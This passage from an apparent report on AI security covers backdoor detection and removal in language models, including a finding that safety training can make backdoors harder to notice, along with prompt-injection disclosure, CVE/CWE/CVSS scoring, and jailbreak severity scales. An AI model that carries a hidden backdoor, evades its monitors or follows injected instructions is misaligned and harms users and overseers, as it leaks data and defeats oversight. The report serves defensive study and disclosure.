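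Newer detectors have made some progress. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three signs of a backdoor:

- The model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt.
- It tends to memorise the poisoned training examples, and can be made to reveal fragments of them.
- Incomplete or corrupted versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

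The scanner extracts memorised text from a model, looks for suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it found 36 of 41 altered models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also recovered a working trigger for most of six models with a backdoor for insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's files, so a company that rents its mail assistant cannot use it and has to rely on the developer.

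*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that was tested on a model with a known backdoor. The method's highest-ranked results were phrases closely related to the trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor. An assessor who did not already know about the backdoor would have a useful lead but no proof. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods for examining a model before deployment focus mainly on backdoors that target a fixed output, namely a specified category or token.

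The alternative is to monitor the model in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity could detect when a backdoor was about to take effect, with an AUC above 0.99. Some worked without any information about the trigger. But the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and an attacker who knew about such a monitor could train a backdoor to avoid it.

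### Backdoors that nobody planted

TrojAI's detectors sometimes found triggers in clean models. A model can learn a shortcut that happens to work on its training data, and someone who discovers the shortcut can use it like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) explains that if most training pictures of cows show them standing in grass, a classifier may rely on the grass. Anyone could then influence its answer by changing the background.

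The Purdue team developed a filter, Ex-Ray, to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a classifier recognises two people, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. A patch that looks like Brian's nose would make the classifier mistake Alex for Brian, but this trigger is natural because it reflects a real difference between them. Ex-Ray identifies which internal features distinguish two classes and which features a suspicious patch activates. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing scanners, one by 17 to 41 percent, another by 25 percent and the third by 2 to 15 percent.

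Whether an assessor should use such a filter depends on what the customer wants to know. A customer who suspects sabotage needs to know whether somebody planted the trigger, because a natural trigger is no reason to accuse the supplier. The distinction matters much less to a customer who only wants to know whether the model is safe to use, since an attacker can exploit both planted and natural triggers. TrojAI scored detectors for the first purpose, so finding a serious natural trojan in a clean model counted as a false alarm, even though it might have been the most useful thing the customer could learn.

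Natural trojans also make it hard to define a backdoor by behaviour alone. Two models could respond to the same patch in the same way, one because of poisoned data and the other because of carelessly chosen pictures. NIST's taxonomy would cover the poisoning of the first model, but would cover the second only once somebody exploited the shortcut. Yet both have the same vulnerability, and the developer may have to repair them in the same way.

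### What an alarm is worth

About half of TrojAI's models were altered to carry a backdoor. The share is presumably far smaller among models that people download, so an alarm about one of those is much more likely to be false.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is altered and that a detector is right 90 percent of the time on altered and clean models alike. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are altered, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 9,990 of the 99,900 clean ones. The probability that a flagged model is really altered is therefore

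90 / (90 + 9,990) ≈ 0.9 percent.

In a set where half the models were altered, 90 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If the detector raises no alarm, the chance that a model was altered falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000, but the remaining risk is low largely because it was small to begin with.

For at least half of the alarms in this example to be true, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 0.09 percent of clean models. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false alarm rate was that low, testers would have to run the detector on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI's largest withheld test set had 504 models, including altered ones. Microsoft's result of no false alarms on 13 clean models is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 21 percent.

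A second test can help. If another detector is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, a model that both flag has a 7.5 percent chance of being altered. But the mistakes may not be independent, since a natural trojan could mislead both detectors. Peraton's team suggests a better combination, using fast weight analysis to pick out suspicious models and trigger inversion to examine them. If the second stage recovers a trigger, the assessor can try it on the model. That test provides much stronger evidence than another probability, though it does not show who put the trigger there.

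Nobody knows how many models in circulation are altered. Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and that tests of models from public repositories with TrojAI's methods had not identified any coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. The lack of known cases suggests that such attacks are rare. But the detectors would probably have missed a well-made backdoor in a large language model, so the tests provide little evidence about how common those backdoors are.

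### Removing a backdoor

A customer who finds a backdoor can discard the model, but a large model may be too valuable to discard. IARPA added backdoor removal to the programme in its second phase, from 2022. Some methods train the model further on clean data or delete the units that respond to the trigger. Others leave the model unchanged and reject or clean suspicious inputs. All of these methods can worsen performance on ordinary tasks, with no benefit if the model had no backdoor.

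TrojAI's score for removal, called fidelity, takes both effects into account:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀.

A₀ and A₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on normal inputs before and after. A perfect repair scores 1. A repair that halves the trigger's success rate and reduces accuracy by a tenth scores 0.45. For a clean model, the score uses only the second part of the formula.

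On image classifiers, SRI's best method had a fidelity of 0.94 or 0.97 (the final report gives both figures). The method compares the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrects the activity if it looks wrong. It learned to do this from 288 similar models, half of which had known backdoors, and a customer would rarely have such a collection.

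The results on language models were much worse. The best entry in the October 2024 removal round scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66 percent of the time on the models it had treated. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so even a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. Two entries reduced the models' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to about 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

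Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing backdoors is an unsolved problem, and that a defender cannot be certain a treated model is free of them. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which ordinary safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models. Training the models on adversarial prompts sometimes taught them to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the backdoors harder to notice.

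More specialised methods may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites one that trains a model to behave well even when someone disturbs its internal activity. This method improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) helps explain why precise repairs are difficult. It studied models with a harmless backdoor that made them switch from English to French or German. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, whereas suppressing features elsewhere in the model stopped it. A repair aimed only at the features that detect the trigger could therefore leave the behaviour in place.

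The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a competition to remove backdoors from language models, produced the most encouraging scores so far. It ran from November 2025 to February 2026 and scored entries by the geometric mean of usefulness and backdoor removal. Across six tasks, the winning team averaged 91.0 out of 100, while models trained only on clean data averaged 87.5. On the two text-generation tasks, even the organisers' simple baseline beat the clean models. The repaired models were not necessarily safer than the clean ones, because they could also have gained points by being more useful.

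The baseline averaged the weights of several backdoored models that the organisers supplied for each task. If the models have different backdoors, averaging can dilute each backdoor while preserving the abilities the models share. A customer with a single suspicious model cannot do this and, unlike the contestants, does not know whether the model has a backdoor.

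## How is a single flaw reported, named and scored?

A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's product usually reports it privately to the supplier, waits for a fix and then publishes the details. Under this practice, called coordinated disclosure, a flaw that counts as a vulnerability normally gets a CVE identifier, a weakness type from CWE and a severity score. People who run the product can then check whether the flaw affects them and how quickly they need to act. The process developed around programming errors, but a prompt injection flaw in the software platform GitLab has gone through every step.

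### A leak from GitLab

Programmers use GitLab to store code and to discuss each bug or task on a page called an issue, which a project can keep private. A researcher with the username joaxcar found that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab's Enterprise Edition. The attacker needed an ordinary account and some action by another user.

The researcher reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for such reports and runs on the HackerOne platform. GitLab is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), one of the organisations that the CVE Program authorises to assign identifiers, so it could name the flaw in its own product. It reserved the identifier CVE-2024-3303 on 4 April 2024. Reserving an identifier lets the people repairing a flaw refer to it before the public knows about it.

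GitLab (2025) published the record ten months later, on 13 February 2025, crediting joaxcar and telling customers to upgrade. Every version from 16.0 onwards had the flaw, and GitLab released repaired versions for three lines of the product.

The record's public description is a single sentence. The record links to the bounty report and to GitLab's issue about the flaw, but GitLab marked both as restricted when it published the record. This protected customers who had not yet upgraded, but it also prevented outsiders from seeing how the repair worked. Nobody knows how to stop a language model from ever treating data as instructions, so GitLab probably blocked one route for the attack, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

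GitLab classified the flaw as CWE-1427, the weakness type for prompt injection. That type did not yet exist when GitLab reserved the flaw's identifier. According to MITRE's *CWE-1427*, Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and MITRE added it to the list that November. If GitLab had published its record that summer, it would have had to choose a more general type.

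NIST, which adds severity and product data to CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), processed the flaw in August 2025. The change history in *CVE-2024-3303* shows that NIST entered the weakness type as "NVD-CWE-noinfo", its code for insufficient information, even though GitLab had already supplied a specific type. Anyone who searched only NVD's own classifications for prompt injection would have missed this case.

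### Which flaws qualify

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, which *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) reproduces, requires a problem in software, firmware, hardware or a service component. The problem must result from a weakness that someone can exploit, and exploiting it must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The GitLab flaw qualifies easily because it let people read something the product was supposed to keep private.

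A jailbreak alone usually doesn't qualify as a vulnerability. Suppose an employee gets the mail assistant to write lock-picking instructions that its developer trained it to refuse. The employee has broken the developer's policy, but has not read anyone else's mail, altered any data or stopped the assistant from working. If the same trick made the assistant reveal a colleague's salary letter, it would breach confidentiality. The vulnerability would then be in the product, which gave the assistant access to a letter the employee had no right to read.

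Whether a manipulated model is a security problem depends on the system around it. In its entry on prompt injection, MITRE calls the consequences "entirely contextual". A product that only displays the model's answer might show something offensive, while one that runs the answer as code could let an attacker take over a computer.

In January 2025 the CVE Program's AI working group was still drafting a document on when to assign identifiers, and the CVE Board (2025) agreed to publish a blog post first so that the formal guidance would not surprise people. The post, "CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities", went live on 18 February, five days after GitLab's record. According to the Board's February 2025 minutes, the working group also asked CNAs and others working on AI for comments.

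By October the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products with AI features. The problems it covers include prompt injection and bugs in how programs load model files. The CVE Board's minutes of October 2025 record the group's view that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. Board members still wanted more precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

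Much depends on the supplier, because many suppliers are the CNAs for their own products. OpenAI's (2025) policy, published in November, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour, and directs people to report them through separate channels. It limits identifiers to important, exploitable flaws in software that OpenAI distributes, and generally rules them out for flaws on its servers.

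The last rule has a practical reason. When OpenAI repairs its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so they don't need an identifier to find the right patch. But a customer might still want to know that its data had been exposed for six months. Public records also make buyers more aware of the risks. In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, Dempsey and Grotto expect this to be one benefit of applying disclosure policies to machine learning. They think too many organisations that adopt machine learning are oblivious to its vulnerabilities.

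Not all suppliers follow OpenAI's rule. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, has a CVE identifier even though Copilot runs largely on Microsoft's servers. When a finder and a supplier disagree about a published record, the CVE Program's policy is to present both views and let readers decide. Some participants at the October board meeting preferred that a panel with varied perspectives make the final decision.

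### Can a model have a CVE?

NVIDIA argues that identifiers should be assigned to applications and frameworks, and almost never to models. It has a stake in this position because it publishes models and would have to deal with any identifiers assigned to them. However, it also publishes software for running models and accepts that flaws in such software should have identifiers, so it is not simply trying to avoid scrutiny.

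NVIDIA proposes asking two questions about any supposed vulnerability in a model. Did the model fail at its intended function in a way that violates a security property? Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it? NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is nearly always no.

The GitLab case fits this view well. The record names a product and its versions, so a customer who reads it knows what to upgrade. An identifier for the language model behind the feature would have alarmed every other company that used the model, and none of them could have learned from it whether their own products exposed private data.

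NVIDIA is less convincing about exceptions. It makes only one, for a deliberately poisoned model, because users can replace the file. But a model can also learn an exploitable shortcut by accident, like the classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows. If the shortcut is specific to one published model, users can replace that file too, even if they can't find out whether anyone planted the shortcut. A serious accidental flaw of this kind should therefore also be eligible under NVIDIA's second question.

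Every language model can be jailbroken, but attacks succeed far more often on some models than on others, as CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models showed. CVE records are poorly suited to showing this difference because they list affected versions and have no standard field for an attack's success rate. Regular tests that compare models are more useful to a buyer.

Two security companies are more concerned about the lack of a common system. In *No CVE, no problem?*, written for Zafran, Keller blames inconsistent reporting and uneven repairs on the lack of an agreed standard. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* recommends adding standards for AI vulnerabilities to established frameworks such as the CVE Program. Both companies sell security products, so they too have a commercial interest. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* covers problems that fall outside the definition, such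 as bias. A biased model may do serious harm without a security breach, and broader CVE rules would not necessarily help the people affected.

### Four weaknesses in CWE

The CWE list has more than 900 weaknesses. In version 4.20, released in April 2026, MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* groups together four of them:

- CWE-1039: an automated recognition system does not adequately detect or handle adversarial changes to its input.
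- CWE-1426: a product does not properly check what a generative model produces.
- CWE-1427: a product builds prompts in a way that leads the model to confuse outside text with the developer's instructions.
- CWE-1434: a product uses insecure settings for running a model, such as those that control how random its answers are.

None of these is specifically about poisoned training data, memorised records or copying a model. RAND's framework, by comparison, has 31 classes of vulnerability for generative systems alone. The gap exists partly because, as MITRE points out, many reported AI vulnerabilities come from weaknesses that are common in all kinds of software and already have CWE entries. Cisco, which helps to lead the CWE working group on AI, reports that the July 2024 release added CWE-1426, updated CWE-1039, and added AI-related examples to the existing entries on SQL injection and code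 injection.

The rest of the gap is harder to close because, as of CWE 4.20, MITRE finds it "still difficult to distinguish" common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses. Much of the research has focused on attacks. MITRE also thinks the distinction between instructions and data matters less for CWE than AI specialists suppose. CWE describes most weaknesses as insecure behaviour, which may come from a design, a line of code, a setting or training data.

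In CWE-1427, MITRE lists "prompt injection" as an attack-oriented name for the weakness, but advises that jailbreaks and prompts built from untrusted third-party sources might need a different type. A stranger's email to the mail assistant is one such source, so CWE-1427 may be the wrong type for the form of prompt injection that worries companies most, and MITRE does not name a better one. Yet MITRE also tells developers in the same entry to treat outside sources as potentially malicious, which suggests that MITRE meant the entry to cover them.

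MITRE also files the weakness under command injection and, in the January 2026 version of the entry, rates proper cleaning of the input as a highly effective defence. The rating is right for ordinary commands but not for prompts, as David C's comparison with SQL injection showed. A harmful email may contain only ordinary words. A developer who relied on the rating would probably put too much effort into filters and too little into permissions.

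CWE 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026 with 16 new weaknesses, bringing the total to 956. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) does not count AI weaknesses separately, and the only new entry it discusses at length concerns hardware design. The detailed list of changes from version 4.20 would show whether the group of four has grown.

The new version lets entries place a weakness in a phase of AI development, whereas older entries had to use the phases of ordinary software. In the entry for prompt injection, for example, MITRE had put inadequate training under "implementation", alongside mistakes in writing code. Entries can also record that two weaknesses overlap, and specify which aspects of a weakness they concern, such as a behaviour or a type of technology. These additions could help with the confusion over prompt injection once somebody rewrites the entries. MITRE has also renamed its categories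 "groupings". It released version 4.21 at the same time for people whose tools cannot read the new format.

### How a severity score works

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw a score from 0 to 10. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions, and a formula combines the numbers assigned to the answers. GitLab and NVD both used version 3.1 to score CVE-2024-3303 but answered two of the questions differently. GitLab's answers are in its CVE record, and NVD's are in *CVE-2024-3303* (NVD, 2025).

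| Question | GitLab | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network (0.85) | Anywhere on the network (0.85) |
| How complex is the attack? | High (0.44) | Low (0.77) |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | Low (0.62) | Low (0.62) |
| Must another user do something? | Yes (0.62) | Yes (0.62) |
| Does the harm extend beyond the vulnerable component? | No | No |
| Harm to confidentiality | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
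| Harm to integrity | High (0.56) | None (0) |
| Harm to availability | None (0) | None (0) |
| Score | 6.4 | 5.7 |

When the harm stays within the vulnerable component, the formula has two parts. If C, I and A are the numbers for harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, then

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)].

The second part, exploitability, is 8.22 times the product of the first four numbers in the table. If there is any impact, the score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. GitLab's answers give 5.18 + 1.18 = 6.36, which rounds up to 6.4. NVD's give 3.60 + 2.07 = 5.67, which rounds up to 5.7.

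Both scores fall in the medium band, from 4.0 to 6.9, but the assessors disagreed on integrity and complexity, and the two differences partly cancel out. GitLab's answer on integrity combined with NVD's on complexity would have given 7.3, which is high, while the opposite combination would have given 4.8. The public description mentions only the exposure of an issue's contents, which supports NVD's answer on integrity, but GitLab knew more about the flaw and may have had a good reason for its answer.

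CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added a third assessment to the record on the day of publication. It used Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which produces a decision about what to do instead of a score. CISA recorded no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack, but rated the technical impact as "total", the higher of two levels. That rating is hard to reconcile with the leak of a private issue.

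### What the scores assume

CVSS has no field for an attack's success rate. An assessor rates an attack's complexity as high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and as low otherwise. This is crude but usable for a race condition, an ordinary bug that appears only when two events happen in a certain order. It leaves out much of what a tester has measured about a prompt injection. A high rating multiplies the exploitability score by 0.57 compared with a low one, whether the attack works half the time or once in a thousand tries.

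The formula also counts only harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attack that harms none of these scores 0, however easy it is. A jailbreak that gave anyone detailed help with a biological weapon would score 0 if it did nothing else. The designers of CVSS set out to measure the security of computer systems, so the score cannot rank jailbreaks by how dangerous they are.

The dispute over models and products also affects the question of whether harm extends beyond the vulnerable component. An assessor who treats the language model as the vulnerable component and GitLab's stored data as separate might answer yes, and that change alone would raise GitLab's score from 6.4 to 7.7. CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, replaced this question with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems, but an assessor still has to decide where the vulnerable system ends.

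Other criticisms of CVSS apply to all software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary from a security practitioner, objects that the basic score does not account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does. It cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. In its directive to federal agencies, CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines with SSVC. CVSS has optional questions that let an organisation adjust a score to its own circumstances, but in the commentator's experience most do not use them.

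The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. It is trained on records of past attacks, so its estimates for prompt injection are presumably based on few examples. It doesn't produce estimates for jailbreaks without a CVE identifier.

### Scales for AI flaws

The search for a jailbreak scale became urgent in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access worldwide because it could not reliably check users' nationality. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic then found that several less capable models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce what the researchers had demonstrated.

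When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it proposed a severity scale, and said that there was no agreed way for developers and governments to discuss how serious a jailbreak was. IT Brief gives its name as Cyber Jailbreak Severity, with levels from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It uses four criteria:

- Capability gain is how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools, including weaker models.
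- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone can obtain the technique.

The June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. The criterion is sensible, because an attacker gains little from breaking a strong model to get something that a weak model provides freely. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that makes the incident look minor, which is a good reason to have somebody other than the developer do the scoring. A score also needs a date, because discoverability can change overnight if a technique known to three people becomes public.

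0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for flaws in generative AI, treats other models very differently. Its score is

10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3D),

where V is the share of tested vendors whose models are affected, M is the share of tested models, R measures how well the technique transfers to other subjects and D measures how dangerous the output is. Suppose a technique gets full marks for R and D. If it works on all the models tested, it scores 10. If it works for only one vendor in five and two models in ten, it scores 6.8.

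A technique that works on many models therefore scores higher with 0DIN, whereas on Anthropic's scale the score is lower if other models give the same help. Anthropic's scale is closer to measuring how much danger one model adds to the world, and 0DIN's is closer to measuring how many developers have something to fix. A government considering export controls on one model needs a measure like Anthropic's, while a bounty programme deciding what to pay for might reasonably prefer one like 0DIN's.

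Anthropic has been developing its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a framework modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and how easily people can deploy them (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*). These criteria are close to Anthropic's.

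OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026, covers data poisoning, model manipulation and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks, and starts with the risks of agents. The Resilient Cyber commentary, written by a founding member of AIVSS, favours merging the various efforts, preferably under OWASP or a similar organisation. It argues that people will doubt a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. AIVSS's founding members include staff of Google, Microsoft and Anthropic as well as of government agencies, so a move to OWASP would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it.

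Resilient Cyber also notes that Anthropic's criteria leave out the deployed system. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and could be a disaster in an agent that controls a company's servers. For the mail assistant, an assessor would want to know which mailboxes it can read and whether it can send messages. Neither the developer nor the finder of a jailbreak can answer this for every customer, so a published severity can only be a starting point, as with CVSS.

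### Bounties and legal protection

Researchers can still earn a reward for reporting flaws that do not qualify for a CVE identifier. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic planned a HackerOne programme to which researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. A reward gives researchers a reason to report a flaw to the developer, but the report need not be made public, unlike a CVE record.

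Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed causes a problem when the fix may never be complete. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days and asks finders not to discuss the flaw publicly while it works on a fix. Once it has "a solution or sufficient mitigation", it agrees a timetable for disclosure with the finder. The supplier and the finder can usually agree on when a coding error is fixed, but they may disagree about prompt injection. If 1 percent of attacks still succeed, one could consider the mitigation sufficient and the other could consider it unsafe. A fixed deadline for disclosure avoids this dispute, but may expose users to an attack that nobody can yet stop.

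Researchers also take a legal risk. Testing another company's system without permission can break computer misuse laws, and trying to jailbreak a hosted model may break its terms of use, so a researcher could lose the account needed for the work. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers or close their accounts if they act in good faith and follow its rules. But a safe harbour for conventional security flaws might not protect someone who tests whether a model gives dangerous advice.

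In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed that AI providers adopt disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal safe harbours. They also proposed standard flaw reports, to make it easier for researchers to submit flaws and for developers to reproduce and sort them. A good report of a learned flaw would need more information than a CVE record contains. The GitLab record gives the affected versions of the product, but a developer trying to reproduce a prompt injection attack would also want to know the model's version and settings, the tools connected to it, how many attempts were made and how many succeeded.

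The need for good reports has become more urgent because AI now produces so many reports. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on the subject, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Participants described duplicates, false positives and reports of flaws that did not exist, and said that automation had helped only a little. Speakers asked for short reports with evidence, such as a working demonstration or a test, and if possible a proposed fix. The forum was mainly about AI tools that find flaws in ordinary software, but the same overworked staff may also have to judge reports about AI systems.

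The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they find in other people's products. They would have to supply reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. If the supplier is not a CNA, the AI company could publish after 72 hours unless another CNA had already done so. That is a short time for a small supplier to respond, especially if the flaw cannot be repaired by changing a line of code.

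### Flaws that many models share

When the same flaw appears in many ordinary software products, the cause is often a shared component, such as a library. The library's maintainers fix it once, and everyone who uses the library can track the fix by a single identifier. Jailbreaks and prompt injections also affect many products. In Gray Swan's 2026 competition, one family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models. But those models came from different developers and shared no file that could be patched. They were vulnerable because developers train language models in similar ways.

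Someone who finds such an attack may have to report it to each developer separately, under different rules about scope, rewards and secrecy. One developer may reject it as a jailbreak while another pays for it. If the first developer to fix the flaw publishes the details, it exposes the customers of all the others. The finder may also not know which other models are affected, and testing the attack on all of them increases the legal risk.

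Longpre and colleagues recommended shared infrastructure for passing flaw reports to everyone affected. Reaching model developers is feasible, since Gray Swan has already sent each participating developer the attacks that worked on its models. Companies that build products on those models are harder to reach. The maker of an email assistant, for example, may be the only one able to limit what a successful attack can do, but it would not receive a report sent only to model developers. Lohn and Hoffman's recommendation that disclosures inform users as well as vendors matters more here than it did for image classifiers in 2022.

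## What do the vulnerability databases contain, and what do they miss?

The CVE list is public, so anyone can search it for flaws in AI products. Several companies and universities have done so, and their totals for 2024 range from four to more than 1,500. The totals differ mainly because these groups disagree about which records to include.

### How many records concern AI?

The largest count comes from *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro. They searched 330,239 CVE records and found 6,086 from 2018 to 2025 that affect AI systems. Of these, 2,130 were from 2025, or 4.42 percent of all CVE records that year. AI-related records grew by 34.6 percent in 2025, about twice as fast as CVE records in general.

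Trend Micro searched for AI-related records by keyword, then used a language model to check the results. The resulting set includes many flaws that few people would associate with AI. Just over half of the records, 3,127, concern graphics processors and other hardware, including NVIDIA's drivers. A flaw in a graphics driver matters to a company that trains models, but it may matter just as much to someone who uses the same processor for games. Trend Micro sells protection against the flaws it counts, so it has a reason to prefer a broad definition.

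In an independent count, *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) classed 1.57 percent of about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 as relevant to AI, or about 2,000. Trend Micro's figures for the same years give 3.3 percent. Without the hardware records, Trend Micro's share would fall to between 1.4 and 1.8 percent, depending on how many of those records date from before 2021. Hardware could therefore explain the whole gap, though the match may be a coincidence. Maugeri also relied on language models, one to classify each record and another to criticise the result.

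Narrower definitions give much smaller totals. *An Analysis of Real-World Vulnerabilities and Root Causes*, by Moia, Meneses and Sanz, found 719 CVEs from 2019 to 2024 in 93 software libraries related to language models. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025), a company blog post, counted only flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations. It found four for 2024, all prompt injection, whereas Trend Micro's count for that year was 1,583.

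### Ordinary flaws and inherent weaknesses

For *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 flaws in 230 open-source components listed by Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI. Five security researchers checked by hand whether each exploit depended on something a language model did. Only 41 did, or 1.4 percent. In an earlier dataset of 1,229 flaws, 11 did.

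One excluded flaw was in Transformers, a widely used library for language models. A malicious model file could run code while the program was loading it, before the model had processed any text. A flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications, did count because the attacker had to get the model to write code that the application then executed.

Even the 41 flaws are only partly inherent to the model. In 20 of them, the application ran code or expressions that the model had generated. The model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions comes from how it works, but running its output unchecked is an ordinary design mistake that developers can correct. Assessors rated 21 of the 41 flaws (51 percent) critical, compared with 11 percent of the scored records in Trend Micro's count.

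The figure of 41 is probably too low, because Ma and colleagues left out cases with too little evidence and covered open-source components, which exclude commercial products such as Copilot. Maugeri classified about a third of AI-relevant records as attacks on AI itself and the rest as traditional flaws in the AI supply chain. For the software both studies cover, Ma and colleagues' hand review is more trustworthy because the reviewers reconstructed the exploits, whereas Maugeri recommends that future work use fuller sources than the CVE write-ups.

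In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied security advisories on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They searched by keyword and found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, but 35 of these concerned packages unrelated to language models. They read a random sample of 100 of the remaining 260 and found prompt injection in 18. This share is much higher than the 1.4 percent Ma and colleagues found, probably because Shifat and colleagues started with advisories that mentioned language models, while Ma and colleagues started with every known flaw in their chosen components.

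Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding weakness. The most common types were old ones such as code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialisation, in which a program loads a data file in a way that lets the file run code. They also point out that the advisories have no field recording whether a model was involved, so researchers have to read them one by one.

The weakness type for prompt injection, CWE-1427, could partly serve as such a field. By 15 October 2026, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 records with this tag, at least ten published since May. They include flaws in GitLab, Microsoft's Edge browser and an Amazon toolkit for agents. But the tag is unreliable. One of the 19 records concerns a calculator service that runs mathematical expressions as code without checking them, which is ordinary code injection. A search for the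 tag would also miss many flaws that involve a model, because 27 of the 41 that Ma and colleagues identified have older types such as code injection and SQL injection.

| Count | What it includes | Period | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues | AI software and hardware, including graphics drivers | 2018–2025 | 6,086 |
| Ma and colleagues, all flaws | 230 open-source AI components | 2023–2025 | 2,888 |
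| Maugeri | CVEs relevant to AI | 2021–2025 | About 2,000 |
| Moia and colleagues | 93 libraries related to language models | 2019–2024 | 719 |
| Ma and colleagues, hand review | Exploits that need a language model | 2023–2025 | 41 |
| GCVE | Records tagged CWE-1427 | To October 2026 | 19 |
| Fluency Security | AI frameworks and their implementations | 2024 | 4 |

Some inherent weaknesses rarely appear in the databases, whichever definition of a vulnerability they use. A model may have memorised training data and be open to adversarial examples without having a single record, and NVIDIA thinks it is right to leave these weaknesses out.

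### Flaws that attackers have exploited

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that CISA knows attackers have used. It added seven in early September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). The affected products include LiteLLM, which passes an application's requests to different language models; Kestra, which automates workflows; Starlette, a general framework for web services that many AI tools use; and equipment from SonicWall, which makes network security products. Of these four, only LiteLLM is specifically for language models. An intruder who took over a LiteLLM gateway might be able to read a company's prompts without having to fool any model.

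The security company Expel analysed more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 AI vendors in August 2026 and found evidence of exploitation for 4.2 percent. Expel counted signs that exploitation was likely as well as attacks in the wild, so the share with confirmed attacks may be lower. Truesec, another security company, observed the same month that reports of vulnerabilities in general kept rising without a matching rise in the number known to be exploited.

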